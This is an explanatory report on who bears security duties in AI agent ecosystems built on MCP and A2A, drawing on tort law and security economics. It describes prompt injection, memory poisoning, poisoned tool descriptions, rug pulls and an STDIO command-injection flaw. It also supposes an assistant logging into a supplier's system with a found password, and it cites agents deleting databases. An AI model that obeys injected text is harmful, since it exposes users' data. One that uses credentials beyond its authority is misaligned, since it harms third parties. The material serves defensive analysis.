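# Who is responsible for the security of AI agent ecosystems

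## Who are the parties in an AI agent ecosystem, and what can go wrong between them?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to carry out tasks for someone. While a chatbot can draft a reply to an email, an agent can also search the mailbox, send the reply and move the message to a folder. It needs software from outside the model to do this: a program to run it, connections to other services, and tools that someone has published. Different organisations usually own these parts, which make up an agent ecosystem together with the people who use them.

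There is no settled rule for which of these organisations must prevent, notice or repair a security failure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body of large AI developers, describes agent security as a responsibility shared by developers, deployers, tool providers, third parties and users. How they could share it depends on what each does, sees and controls.

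### How the parts connect

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most widely used open protocol for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released it in November 2024. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it set up under the Linux Foundation with OpenAI, Google and others (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, *From TCP/IP to MCP*, 2026). The Agentic AI Foundation had 247 member organisations by August 2026 (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, 2026).

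The Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides the work between a host, a client and a server. The host is the application in front of the user, such as a desktop assistant or a code editor. It keeps the conversation, asks the user for permission and passes requests to the model. The host creates one client for each server, and that client exchanges messages only with that server. The server offers tools or data, and can run on the user's computer or elsewhere. MCP's architecture page states as a design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers.

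A typical exchange starts with the client asking the server what tools it has. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a list of required inputs. The host passes these to the model, the model picks a tool based largely on its description, and the client sends the call. Model Context Protocol (2026) removed the opening handshake and the session in its July 2026 specification release, so each request now carries its own protocol version and client identity.

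Agent2Agent (A2A) does a similar job between agents. Google launched it in April 2025, and it joined the same foundation as MCP in August 2026. *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) explains that an agent publishes an agent card describing what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and hand over tasks. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) calls the side that sets the task the client agent and the side that does it the remote agent. Neither organisation has to show the other how its agent works inside. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)* page presents this as an advantage, but it also means the client side must take a good deal on trust. Version 1.0 of the protocol, from March 2026, added signed cards. A signature helps to establish who issued a card, but not whether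 the agent behaves as described.

### One request from end to end

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small building firm asks an email assistant to file this month's invoices. The assistant is a host application that the firm bought from a software company. It sends the request to a model, along with descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a call to a tool that moves messages. That tool belongs to a server that the firm's IT contractor found in a registry some months ago. Nobody at the firm has met the server's author.

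The host checks whether the call needs the bookkeeper's approval and then sends it. The server uses the mailbox access the firm gave it at installation, finds eleven messages with invoices attached, moves them to a folder and reports back. The host passes the report to the model, and the bookkeeper reads that the assistant has filed eleven invoices.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
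|---|---|---|
| User (the bookkeeper) | The request, any approval prompts, the final answer | The request; whether a call that needs approval goes ahead |
| Deployer (the building firm) | Its own accounts, and the logs that its suppliers give it | Which tools staff may use, and with what permissions |
| Host application (the email assistant) | The full conversation, each tool call and its result | Which servers to connect, what reaches the model, which calls need approval |
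| Model provider | Whatever the host sends to the model, including email text and tool descriptions | The model's training and safeguards, and so the calls it tends to propose |
| Registry | The server's listing, and its code if the registry inspects it | Whether the server stays in the catalogue, and with what warnings |
| Tool server | The details of the call, and any mail that its access covers | The mailbox, its own code, its own tool descriptions |
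| Protocol designer (the MCP maintainers) | Nothing of this request | The rules and the official code on which the others build |
| Anyone who emails the firm | Their own message | Text that the model will read |

The host has access to the most information. The model provider receives much of the same material, but the host decides what to send and whether to carry out the call that comes back. The tool server does not receive the conversation, but this gives the bookkeeper only limited protection because MCP's principle about conversations does not restrict access to the mailbox. A server with a key to the whole mailbox can read ten years of correspondence even when its task is to move eleven messages. People who email the firm have no account with any of these companies and no contract about the agent, but what they write is still sent to the model.

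A hosting platform, as distinct from a host application, is a company that runs agents, models or tool servers on its own computers for others. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, for example, can run A2A servers for customers. If the author of the invoice tool rents a machine from a cloud company, that company is a hosting platform. It can shut the server down, though it may not know what the tool is for. The email assistant remains the host application wherever it runs.

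One firm can fill several roles. Anthropic trains models, wrote MCP and makes the host application Claude Desktop. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers name Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic among the companies that build both hosts and servers at scale, in a blog post on tool annotations, the labels that servers attach to their tools. Such a company can decide internally what the host should check and what the server should guarantee. In the invoice example, that decision involves two businesses that may never have been in contact.

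The path can also be longer, forming a delegation chain. If the assistant uses A2A to ask an accounting company's agent to match invoices with orders, the bookkeeper's authority passes to a second organisation, which may use tools the building firm has never heard of.

### How many tools and servers there are

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, searched GitHub and the Smithery registry and found 73,338 potential MCP servers by February 2026, which Bucknall and colleagues cite as "over 70,000". Stein then removed duplicates, projects with no GitHub stars, and entries that an AI model judged not to be servers, and kept only servers with clearly defined tools. The remaining 19,388 servers, which have 177,436 tools, are a better guide to what an agent might plausibly connect to.

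A newer count, *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026), lists 78,302 candidate server projects in a dataset exported on 23 June 2026. It draws on five directories, six package registries and code search, so the difference from Stein's total does not measure growth. Tounoussi and colleagues warn that the list can include false positives, which they have not yet counted. Even so, growth has been unusually fast. Bucknall and colleagues estimate that the internet took about two decades to reach a comparable number of connected machines.

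Use is much more concentrated than supply. Servers that Stein could tie to registered companies, such as PayPal or GitHub, provide about 5% of the tools but account for 45 million of 78 million downloads. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. These figures are based on package downloads, which exclude many remote servers and do not show whether anyone ran the tool. In February 2026, 62% of new servers showed signs of AI coding assistance, up from 6% in January 2025.

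It is often hard to tell who depends on whom. Tounoussi and colleagues found 9,200 entries for tool servers in the public configuration files of software projects, but could match only 5,975 of them to a candidate on their list. The rest may include private servers and matches that their method missed.

### How an attack reaches the mailbox

The simplest attack, prompt injection, requires no access to any of this software. An attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. Someone might send the building firm an invoice with a line in white text that tells the agent to forward all messages from the bank to an outside address. The model receives both the bookkeeper's request and the attacker's line as text, and current models cannot reliably tell which of the two to follow. The Frontier Model Forum gives a very similar example and notes that the problem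 is older than agents. Prompt injection is more dangerous with agents because it can lead them to take actions.

If an agent keeps notes between sessions, an attacker's text can end up in them, which is called memory poisoning. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document from a routine web search can corrupt an agent's memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later.

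A poisoned tool description hides instructions in the text that a server supplies about its own tool. The model uses that text to choose a tool, but the bookkeeper may see only the tool's name. The description could include an instruction to send the contact list with every request to move a message. Chu notes that an agent cannot distinguish such a server from a legitimate one. Servers can label their tools as read-only or destructive, but the labels can be false, so the MCP specification requires clients to distrust them unless the server is trusted.

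A tool may also be harmless when the user approves it and turn malicious later, which security practitioners call a rug pull. Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different*, a practitioner's analysis, describes a case in which the client loads a changed tool description without asking for approval again, and the model then gives away a private key. The operator of a remote server can make such a change at any time, while a server on the user's computer changes only when someone installs an update, which gives an opportunity to inspect it.

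This has already happened with an unofficial server for the email service Postmark. Bucknall and colleagues report that its developer published 15 versions before adding code that secretly copied messages to an outside server. A new version is not in itself a warning sign, since servers are updated often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) covers 9,273 historical versions of 515 servers, an average of about 18 each.

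Excessive permissions are a weakness, not an attack, but they largely determine how much damage an attack does. An email assistant that files invoices has to read and move messages. If it can also send and delete them, so can anyone who takes control of it. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. An email assistant that can read and send mail already has all three.

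Users can also assemble the combination themselves. The MCP maintainers cite a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. The developer of a calendar server cannot know what other tools a user has connected, so the maintainers treat risk as a property of the whole session. Adding servers also creates the risk, which Anbiaee and colleagues tested, that the agent runs a tool from the wrong provider because MCP does not require a check that ties a tool to its owner.

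### Harm to people outside

These attacks target the agent and usually hurt its user or deployer first. An agent can also harm people who never chose to deal with it. Suppose the bookkeeper asks for a missing invoice, and the assistant finds a supplier's password in an old email and logs in to the supplier's system to fetch it. No attacker is involved and the building firm gets its invoice, but the assistant has entered the supplier's system without permission. Stein cites real cases in which agents deleted live databases by mistake and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

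The Frontier Model Forum's brief focuses on attacks against agents and accidental harm to users, and leaves aside criminals who use agents to attack others. The supplier does not fit well into these categories. The third parties the brief discusses are mainly merchants and websites that may be able to detect what an agent is authorized to do.

The right defence depends on the kind of harm. A filter that catches hostile text would not have helped the supplier, and an approval prompt might not have either, because the bookkeeper might well have said yes. Limits on which systems the agent could enter would have helped, as would a record showing whose agent it was. Sometimes both kinds of harm occur together. For example, an attacker who takes over the assistant could write to customers from the firm's real address and give them new bank details.

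### Doing a task, answering for it and paying for harm

"Responsible" can describe a party that does a security task, one that must answer for whether the task was done, or one that must pay when harm follows. Suppose the developer of the invoice tool publishes a fix for a flaw, and the IT contractor has the task of installing it. The building firm has promised its suppliers that it will keep its systems up to date, so it is accountable for the installation even though it never touches the software. If the contractor forgets and a thief steals a supplier's bank details, the supplier may claim compensation. Law and contract determine who is liable, and it may not be the contractor.

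The Frontier Model Forum uses "responsibility" mostly to mean tasks, such as deployers isolating agents and keeping logs, or users limiting permissions. The industry's published responsibility tables do the same in more detail. Several parties can share tasks like these, but accountability is harder to share. If the host, the registry and the deployer must all answer for spotting a changed tool description, each may assume that another has checked.

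Disputes over MCP's design are often about this distinction. Bucknall and colleagues argue that the protocol leaves much of the work to downstream developers and end users, and they quote its specification, under which users "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". This requirement gives the bookkeeper a task, but it doesn't settle whether she should have to answer for a server whose description changed overnight, or who bears the loss if the change empties the firm's account.

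## On what grounds should a security duty fall on one party rather than another?

In the invoice example, a tool description changed overnight. The registry could have noticed the change, the email assistant could have asked for approval again, and the building firm could have given the tool fewer permissions. People arguing about who owed a duty usually appeal to one of five principles: the duty belongs to the party that controls the component, can avoid the harm most cheaply, knows most about the risk, profits from the component, or can pay for the harm. Lawyers and economists developed these principles largely for ordinary accidents and defective products, and the principles often point to different parties.

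### Control and the problem of many hands

Control is a natural first ground for assigning a duty, because a party cannot fix what it cannot change. Asking the bookkeeper to repair a tool server's code would make little sense. But several parties usually control some step that leads to a harm. Suppose the changed description leads the assistant to send the firm's contact list to a stranger. The author wrote the description, the registry kept the server in its catalogue, the host passed the text to the model, and the firm granted access to the contacts. If any one of them had acted differently, the attack might have failed.

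The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Thompson preferred to ask whether each official helped cause the outcome and did so voluntarily, and then to examine their excuses. He thought the usual answers, which assign responsibility to whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or to the whole group, distort the idea of responsibility.

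The question about will is harder when an agent is involved. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026), a Microsoft-funded white paper, points out that agents work out their own intermediate steps, so a person's intention is further removed from any particular action than with a fixed script. The bookkeeper wanted her invoices filed, but nobody at the firm wanted the contact list sent outside it.

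Braham and van Hees distinguish responsibility voids from fragmented responsibility. In a void, people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Responsibility for the stolen contact list looks fragmented, since the author is responsible for the hidden instruction and the firm for a needless permission. The case would be closer to a void if the list had been stolen even though every party had followed its contract and industry custom.

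Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem into computing in 1996, when she described four barriers to accountability: many hands, treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without being liable for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits her argument for machine learning. Blaming the computer is especially tempting with an agent, because the software did choose the step that caused the harm.

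One objection to the control principle is that a party can avoid duties by arranging to control very little. A registry that lists servers without inspecting them can truthfully say that it has no influence over their code. But the registry could choose to inspect them, so the principle still applies to it if control includes what a party could choose to do. Control in this sense rules out the parties that could have done nothing, but it often leaves several that could have acted. Published responsibility frameworks try to decide among them by naming one accountable party for each component.

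### The Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947), the federal appeals judge Learned Hand proposed the best-known test of whether a precaution is due. The case concerned a barge that sank in New York harbour in January 1944. A tug, the *Carroll*, had come to collect another vessel from a crowded pier. Its deckhand and a harbourmaster employed by the Grace Line, which had chartered the tug, checked the ropes on a row of barges and cast off a line. The row broke loose, and one barge, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Two tugs could have kept the barge afloat with their pumps, but nobody knew about the leak because the barge's attendant had gone ashore the evening before.

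Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard. He made the answer depend on three things: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L), and the burden of the precaution (B). A precaution is due when

B < P × L.

A $50 precaution is required if it would remove a 1% chance of a $10,000 loss, because the expected loss is $100. Hand concluded that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours.

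Hand's division of the damages is at least as useful for agent ecosystems as his formula. An attendant could not have stopped the row of barges from breaking loose, so the owners of the tug and the Grace Line shared the cost of the collision equally. But an attendant could have noticed the leak, so the barge's owner and the other two each bore a third of the cost of the sinking. Hand therefore treated a failure to prevent and a failure to detect as separate faults. The Grace Line argued that it was not liable because its harbourmaster had no authority over the ropes. Hand rejected this argument because the harbourmaster had been free to use his own judgment.

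The formula needs numbers that people rarely have. Hand had warned in an earlier case that his variables hardly allow a quantitative estimate, and nobody has a trustworthy figure for the yearly chance that an installed tool turns malicious. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises a more radical objection by Professor Rizzo, who argues that technological change and the lack of an objective measure of social cost make efficiency an impossible goal for accident law. He prefers strict liability, under which a party pays for harm however careful it was. A defender of the formula can answer that a rough comparison is often enough. In the barge case, Hand reasoned without figures from the short January days, the busy wartime harbour and the workers' hurry.

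The formula is also easy to misapply, because it must weigh only the additional safety that each further precaution provides. *Legal Theory*, an introduction to law and economics, illustrates this with fireproof paint. The case for a second coat depends on how much safety it adds to the first. Likewise, the case for a second security check on a tool depends on how much security it adds to the first check.

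### The party that can avoid the harm most cheaply

Hand's formula applies to one party at a time, so it can show that two parties each had a precaution worth taking, but not which of them should have taken it. To choose between them, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi looked for the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could prevent the loss at the lowest cost.

The older rules could fail to hold this party responsible, as Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) show in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish edition of *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*. Suppose an accident would cost $100, and the injurer could prevent it for $5 and the victim for $50. Under the traditional rule, a victim who carelessly fails to prevent an accident recovers nothing. The injurer knows this, so it expects the victim to spend the $50 and saves its own $5. The accident is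 prevented, but for $45 more than necessary.

Calabresi and Hirschoff propose that the court ask which party was in the best position to weigh the costs and benefits of precautions and to act on the result, and make that party pay. The court would not weigh the costs and benefits itself. They also point out that the cost of a precaution must be spread over all the accidents it prevents, so a $100 device that prevents ten equal accidents costs $10 per accident. This favours placing duties on registries and host applications, because one check by either can protect thousands of users.

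In theory, the parties could find the cheapest avoider by bargaining. If the building firm stood to lose $100 and the tool's author could prevent the loss for $5, the firm would pay the author to do it. But the firm has never met the author, and finding and negotiating with the supplier of every tool would cost far more than $5, so a rule has to assign the duty instead.

Knowledge matters to the test because a party has to understand a risk before it can weigh it. A tool's author knows what the code does, and a model provider may see similar suspicious descriptions arriving from many customers. But the party that knows about a risk can't always act on it. A model provider, for example, cannot remove a server from somebody else's registry. Calabresi and Hirschoff accept that one party may be better placed to understand a risk and another to act on it, and say that the decision then requires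 comparing the parties' advantages. Another option is to require the party that knows about the risk to report it to one that can act.

If a security duty depended on what a party already knew, a registry could avoid it by never looking at the code it lists. Calabresi and Hirschoff instead ask which party is best placed to find out, so a registry that chooses not to look can still have the duty.

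### An invented example

As an example with invented figures, suppose users have installed a certain kind of tool 10,000 times. Each installation has a 1% chance per year of an attack that costs the user $2,000, so the expected loss is 10,000 × 0.01 × $2,000 = $200,000 a year. As a precaution, the registry can scan tools for malicious code, the host application can run them in a sandbox (an environment that limits which files and networks they can reach), or each user can vet the tool before installing it.

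| Precaution | Yearly cost | Share of losses stopped | Loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry scan | $20,000 | 40% | $80,000 | $60,000 |
| Host sandbox | $50,000 | 60% | $120,000 | $70,000 |
| Vetting by users, at $30 each | $300,000 | 50% | $100,000 | −$200,000 |
| Scan and sandbox, independent failures | $70,000 | 76% | $152,000 | $82,000 |
| Scan and sandbox, if the sandbox already stops all that the scan catches | $70,000 | 60% | $120,000 | $50,000 |

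The cheapest avoider could be either the registry or the host. The registry spends the least, and it pays 25 cents for each dollar of loss prevented, compared with the host's 42 cents, so a court that looked for the lowest cost would choose it. But the host's sandbox produces the larger net gain, and a court that looked for the best single result would choose the host.

Whether the registry and the host should both act depends on how much their failures overlap. The sandbox misses 40% of attacks. If the failures are independent, the scan misses 60% of those, which leaves 24% of all attacks. Adding the scan to the sandbox then prevents another $32,000 of losses for $20,000, so each party owes a duty even though the other has done its part. If the scan catches only attacks that the sandbox would have stopped anyway, the $20,000 prevents no further losses. The scan breaks even when it catches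 a quarter of the attacks that get past the sandbox. To divide the duty sensibly, the registry and the host would have to compare which attacks they miss, because neither has that information alone.

Vetting by individual users costs more than the expected loss it prevents, because every user repeats the same work. Each user spends $30 to halve an expected loss of $20, which saves only $10. But for a company that could lose $50,000 from one bad installation, halving a 1% chance of that loss would save an expected $250 for the same $30. On this comparison, a bank's security team could have a duty to vet even if a bookkeeper does not.

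### Why nobody may act

Suppose now that the losses stay with the users. The registry would spend $20,000 on a scan and the host would spend $50,000, and neither would save itself anything. A user would spend $30 to save $10. So none of them acts, and the $200,000 loss continues, although two of them could have prevented most of it for less than the users would have saved. Economists use the term "externality" for a cost that falls on someone other than the person who decides.

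Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore made this kind of problem central to the study of information security. Bucknall and colleagues quote their conclusion that "incentives are becoming as important as technical design in achieving dependability". Secure protocols face a further difficulty because each adopter may gain almost nothing until the others adopt them too. Bucknall and colleagues give this as one reason secure internet protocols have spread slowly.

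Making the registry and the host each pay half of users' losses does not solve the problem, even though it seems fair. Once the sandbox is running, a scan prevents another $32,000 of losses. The registry's half of that is $16,000, less than the $20,000 the scan costs, so the registry does not scan. If the registry scans first, the host's half of the extra benefit from a sandbox is $36,000, less than the sandbox's $50,000 cost, so the host does not run one. Either way, only one of them takes a precaution, and the other free rides, meaning it benefits from that precaution without paying for one of its own.

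*Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) studies a related case, in which care by either party would be enough to prevent the harm and neither knows the other's costs. Both take too little care, because neither can predict whom a court will identify as the cheapest avoider and care by one reduces the expected liability of both. This is a serious objection to Calabresi's principle for agent ecosystems, because a registry is unlikely to know what a sandbox costs the companies that build host applications.

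Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa suggest fines as a remedy. A regulator can fine a party for breaking a rule whether or not an accident follows, so one party's care does not reduce the other's fine. Alternatively, a party that takes care could recover the cost from those who benefit. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa acknowledge that they assume an ideal regulator, and leave aside the risk that the industry captures it.

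Adding more checks does not always help. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) argues that adding backups can make a system less reliable, because people who know that a colleague could do the job may leave it to that colleague.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

How bad free riding gets depends on how the parties' efforts combine. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, models two parties. Party *i* chooses an effort xᵢ, pays cᵢ for each unit of it, and gains vᵢ if the system works. The probability that the system works is P(F), where F is the combined effort, and each extra unit of F adds less than the one before. The party's expected payoff is

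P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ.

Varian compares three versions of F:

- total effort, where F = x₁ + x₂;
- weakest link, where F is the smaller of x₁ and x₂;
- best shot, where F is the larger of x₁ and x₂.

His example is a city wall. The city's defence may depend on the builders' total work, on the height of the wall at its lowest point, or, if there are several walls, on the height of the highest one.

When security depends on the parties' total effort, each party adds effort until its own gain from one more unit equals the cost of that unit. The party with the higher ratio of benefit to cost wants the most security, and once it has provided that much, the other has no reason to add anything. The party doing the work does too little, because it ignores the other's benefit. It may also be the wrong party, since one with a lot to lose may act even though the other could do the same work for less. Layered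 defences against malicious tools roughly fit this case. A bank that vets every tool its staff use, because it has so much at stake, may be paying a lot for work that a registry could do cheaply for everyone.

Free riding also occurs in the best-shot case, where security depends on whichever party makes the greatest effort. The search for a flaw in a protocol's official code is an example, because once one team has found the flaw and the maintainers have repaired it, a second discovery adds little. Each company that uses the code therefore has some reason to wait for another to look.

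In the weakest-link case, by contrast, no party gains by making more effort than the least careful one, so each party matches the others up to the level it would choose for itself. The party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost therefore sets the level for everyone. For example, if the building firm has given five servers full access to a mailbox, a thief needs to compromise only the least secure one. A delegation chain has the same weakness when each organisation passes on enough authority to do serious damage.

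Growth helps some parts of an ecosystem and harms others. Varian finds that when the parties' costs differ, adding parties makes a total-effort system more reliable but a weakest-link system less reliable, because each newcomer may be more careless than everyone already there. If the parties were identical, voluntary effort in the weakest-link case would already be efficient. But tool servers differ widely, since some belong to large payment companies and others to hobbyists.

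The remedies differ too. When security depends on the parties' total effort, Varian would charge the party with the lowest cost of effort for the losses a failure causes others. That party then considers everyone's losses when it decides how much effort to make. Giving the money to the victims works in his simplest version, but he warns that generous payments could make them less careful and attract many claims.

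Making one party strictly liable does not generally work in the weakest-link case, because that party's extra effort is wasted if the others do not match it. Varian turns instead to a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care. Parties that meet the standard owe nothing, and a party that falls short pays the others' losses. If everyone else meets the standard, each party does best by meeting it too. With a standard, the parties also know which of many possible levels of effort to aim for.

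He adds that a negligence rule also works for total effort, and this holds in the invented example. Suppose the standard requires both a scan and a sandbox, and a party that is the only one to fall short must pay all the remaining losses. If the sandbox is in place, a registry that refuses to scan saves $20,000 but must pay $80,000 in losses. If the scan is in place, a host without a sandbox saves $50,000 but must pay $120,000. Both parties therefore meet the standard, and society gets the $82,000.

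The order in which parties act can undo some of this. When parties act one after another on a total-effort problem, the first can leave the work to those who follow, and security is no better than if they had all acted at once. Varian advises making the party with the lower ratio of benefit to cost move first, so that the more strongly motivated party does the work. But in agent ecosystems the protocol designer moves first whatever its stake in security, because hosts and servers cannot build on its rules until it publishes them.

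Most of Varian's analysis also ignores how an attacker would respond. In a short extension, he finds that the attacker gives up if the defender's cost of security, relative to the value it protects, is lower than the attacker's cost relative to its reward. If it is higher, the defender has to do everything it can. Automated attacks make the second outcome more likely because they are cheap for the attacker.

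### The party that profits and the party that can pay

In the example, $48,000 of losses remain each year even when the registry and the host both meet the standard. Under a negligence rule, users bear these losses, though they may have done nothing wrong. Calabresi and Hirschoff noticed that Hand's test likewise leaves victims to bear the losses from every accident that was not worth preventing. The principles of profit and ability to pay mainly concern these remaining losses.

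The argument that a company should pay for the harm caused by a risky activity it profits from is often called enterprise liability. The company should treat that harm as a cost of doing business, and it can spread the cost over its customers through its prices. Liability also affects how much of the activity the company chooses to do. When a host application decides whether to offer 100 tools or 10,000, it has no reason to count the losses that happen despite its care unless it has to pay for those too.

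This principle is hard to apply to software that people give away. Someone who publishes a free tool server may earn nothing from it, and volunteers faced with a large bill could stop publishing. But a company often profits by selling an assistant built on their work. Under this principle, that company would pay, and it can also choose the tools more carefully.

Scholars dispute whether such liability is worth its cost. Hylton (2013) cites Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who concluded that the case for product liability is weak for a wide range of products, and a direct response by John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky. Customers can already leave a careless seller, which reduces the need for courts. But the supplier whose system the assistant entered with an old password lacks that protection, because it never bought the assistant and cannot cancel it.

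There is a practical reason to assign the duty to a party that can pay: a claim against an anonymous tool author is worthless if nobody can find the author or the author has no money. A party that expects to escape payment also has less reason to be careful. But always holding the richest company liable would often make a model provider pay for a mistake it could not have prevented, and the careless party would have less reason to change because someone else would cover the damage. Insurance can also weaken the incentive to be careful unless the insurer checks precautions or charges careless customers more.

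The answer is to separate the party that compensates the victim from the party that finally bears the loss, as *Carroll Towing* did. The tug's owner could legally limit what it paid, so the barge's owner could collect the whole cost of the collision from the Grace Line. The Grace Line could then claim half of it back from the money the tug's owner had to provide, and would bear any shortfall. The provider of a host application could compensate its users on the same terms and then seek repayment from the tool's author, which would give the provider a reason to identify the author before connecting the tool.

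## What must protocol designers secure, and what may they leave to implementers?

Hosts and servers inherit the protocol designer's choices, so one mistake in the rules or the official code can reach thousands of products. But the designer takes no part when the bookkeeper asks the email assistant to file her invoices, and it cannot see whether the assistant checked with her before moving anything. The designer is therefore well placed to secure the messages that pass between programs, but it can do little to secure what each program does with them.

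### What a specification can enforce

In internet standards, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD a recommendation that a developer may depart from with good reason, and MAY an option. The MCP maintainers use the same words. But nobody needs a licence to build an MCP server, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers can deviate from the specification. A MUST has practical force mainly when the program at the other end can detect a violation.

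Message formats and authentication meet this condition. Since July 2026, every request to a remote server must include its method and tool names in headers, the labels at the top of a web message. A server can reject a request without them, just as it can reject a client without a valid token (a string of characters that works as a temporary key).

Protocol designers also influence implementers through official software development kits (SDKs), libraries that handle the protocol's messages for developers. The main Model Context Protocol SDKs have close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the protocol's release announcement. Developers who use an SDK get its defaults, even if they haven't thought about them. The maintainers also test the SDKs against the specification, and Model Context Protocol announced in 2026 that the official Ruby SDK had passed every scored test. A product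 that uses a conforming SDK can still mishandle its users' data.

User consent is much harder to enforce. A tool server receives a call but cannot check what was on the bookkeeper's screen. If the protocol had a field for "the user has approved this", a careless host could fill it in every time. The July 2026 revision lets a server pause a call to ask for confirmation, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. A server that deletes data could use this as a second check, but it still depends on the host to ask a person.

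The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification acknowledges this limit. It states that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but also that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". This "must" is in lower case, and the specification gives the word its formal meaning only in capitals. The only capitalised keyword in the passage is a SHOULD, which recommends that developers build "robust consent and authorization flows". A host that never asks for consent therefore departs from the project's principles but does not breach a formal requirement in that passage.

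Writing MUST in capitals doesn't guarantee compliance either. MCP requires servers to sanitise tool output (remove harmful content from it), but Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, found that the reference SDK did none of this. Developers know how to strip dangerous code from a web page, but no filter reliably finds hidden instructions in ordinary English. Servers therefore cannot fully comply with the rule, and clients cannot check whether they have. Designers would do more for security by reserving MUST for requirements that one program can test in another, and by building as much of the rest as possible into the SDK's defaults.

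### The trust model in MCP's security policy

Under Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, the maintainers accept reports of authentication bypasses, leaked tokens, hijacked sessions, access to another customer's data and similar problems if the cause lies in the specification or an official SDK. When someone reports a flaw in one SDK, that SDK's maintainers also check whether the others share it, so that the fixes can come out together and no SDK stays exposed after another has published its fix.

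Local servers get much less protection. The client starts such a server on the same computer, and the two may have the same privileges. In the maintainers' words, "a malicious server already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". They therefore don't count it as a vulnerability if either can crash the other, unless an attacker can reach the same code remotely or escape from a sandbox. Because the SDK's "stdio transport is not a sandbox", a company that wants to run a local server with fewer privileges has to enforce the separation itself.

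The full policy, a file named SECURITY.md in the project's code repository, contains the trust model and a list of other behaviours that the maintainers regard as intentional. The Model Context Protocol page on the scope of the project's security group also classes step-by-step advice for securing particular host applications as "documentation for those products rather than protocol work".

Every protocol needs a trust model because no design can defend against everything. If the model is clear, host developers know what protections they have to add. MCP's trust model makes most sense in the setting for which Anthropic first designed the protocol. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, this was a single application, such as Claude Desktop, connected to a server program on the same computer. In that setting, the person who chooses the server also suffers if the choice is bad. The model makes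 much less sense when a company runs the host on its own computers and lets strangers choose the servers.

### The STDIO dispute

Clients exchange messages with local servers through STDIO (standard input and output), the channels that let one program pass text to another. To start a local server, the host reads a configuration that names a program and its options. The SDK passes this command to the operating system, which starts the program.

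In April 2026 the security company OX Security pointed out that the SDK does not check the command before it runs. An attacker who can influence the configuration can choose what the computer runs. This adds little danger on the building firm's own laptop if the IT contractor wrote the configuration. But if a web service lets customers add tool servers through a form and copies what they type into the configuration, a stranger can run commands on the service's computer.

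OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this an architectural decision rather than a coding error, and put the exposure at more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers. It said the problem affected the Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust SDKs. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes the researchers as saying they ran commands on six official services of companies with paying customers and produced 10 CVEs rated high or critical. SecurityWeek reports more than 30 accepted disclosures to affected projects.

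The six live services are better evidence than the headline totals. The security blog flyingpenguin, in *Ox Security Report*, attributes 73 million downloads to MCP's Python SDK, 57 million to LiteLLM and 22 million to FastMCP. LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the SDK, and installing either one normally downloads it too, so the total of 152 million probably counts some installations twice. The total also doesn't show how many copies take their configuration from strangers. The figure of 200,000 servers is well above Stein's count of potential servers, though one project can run in many places.

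Anthropic replied, although it had given MCP to the foundation four months earlier. Bucknall and colleagues report that it said this was not a vulnerability in MCP, because under the trust model client configurations are treated as trustworthy and the developer of the host application is responsible for safeguards. An update to the project's security policy then made that position explicit. SecurityWeek quotes OX's objection that the design "places the entire burden of security on the downstream developer".

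One proposed fix was manifest-only launch. Each server's author would publish a manifest, a file that describes the server and how to start it, and clients would launch only verified servers instead of running any command they received. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this would have broken the launch method of every existing STDIO server. Every server author and client developer would have had to make changes, and the total work increases as the ecosystem grows.

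Both sides of the argument have some commercial interest. OX sells application security and has promoted a webinar and a "cheat sheet" for security leaders alongside its findings (the latter on its page *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*). The main published rebuttal comes from another security vendor, ARMO, which accepts that the research is real but objects to singling out MCP. Code editors, version control systems and package managers have run commands from configuration files for years.

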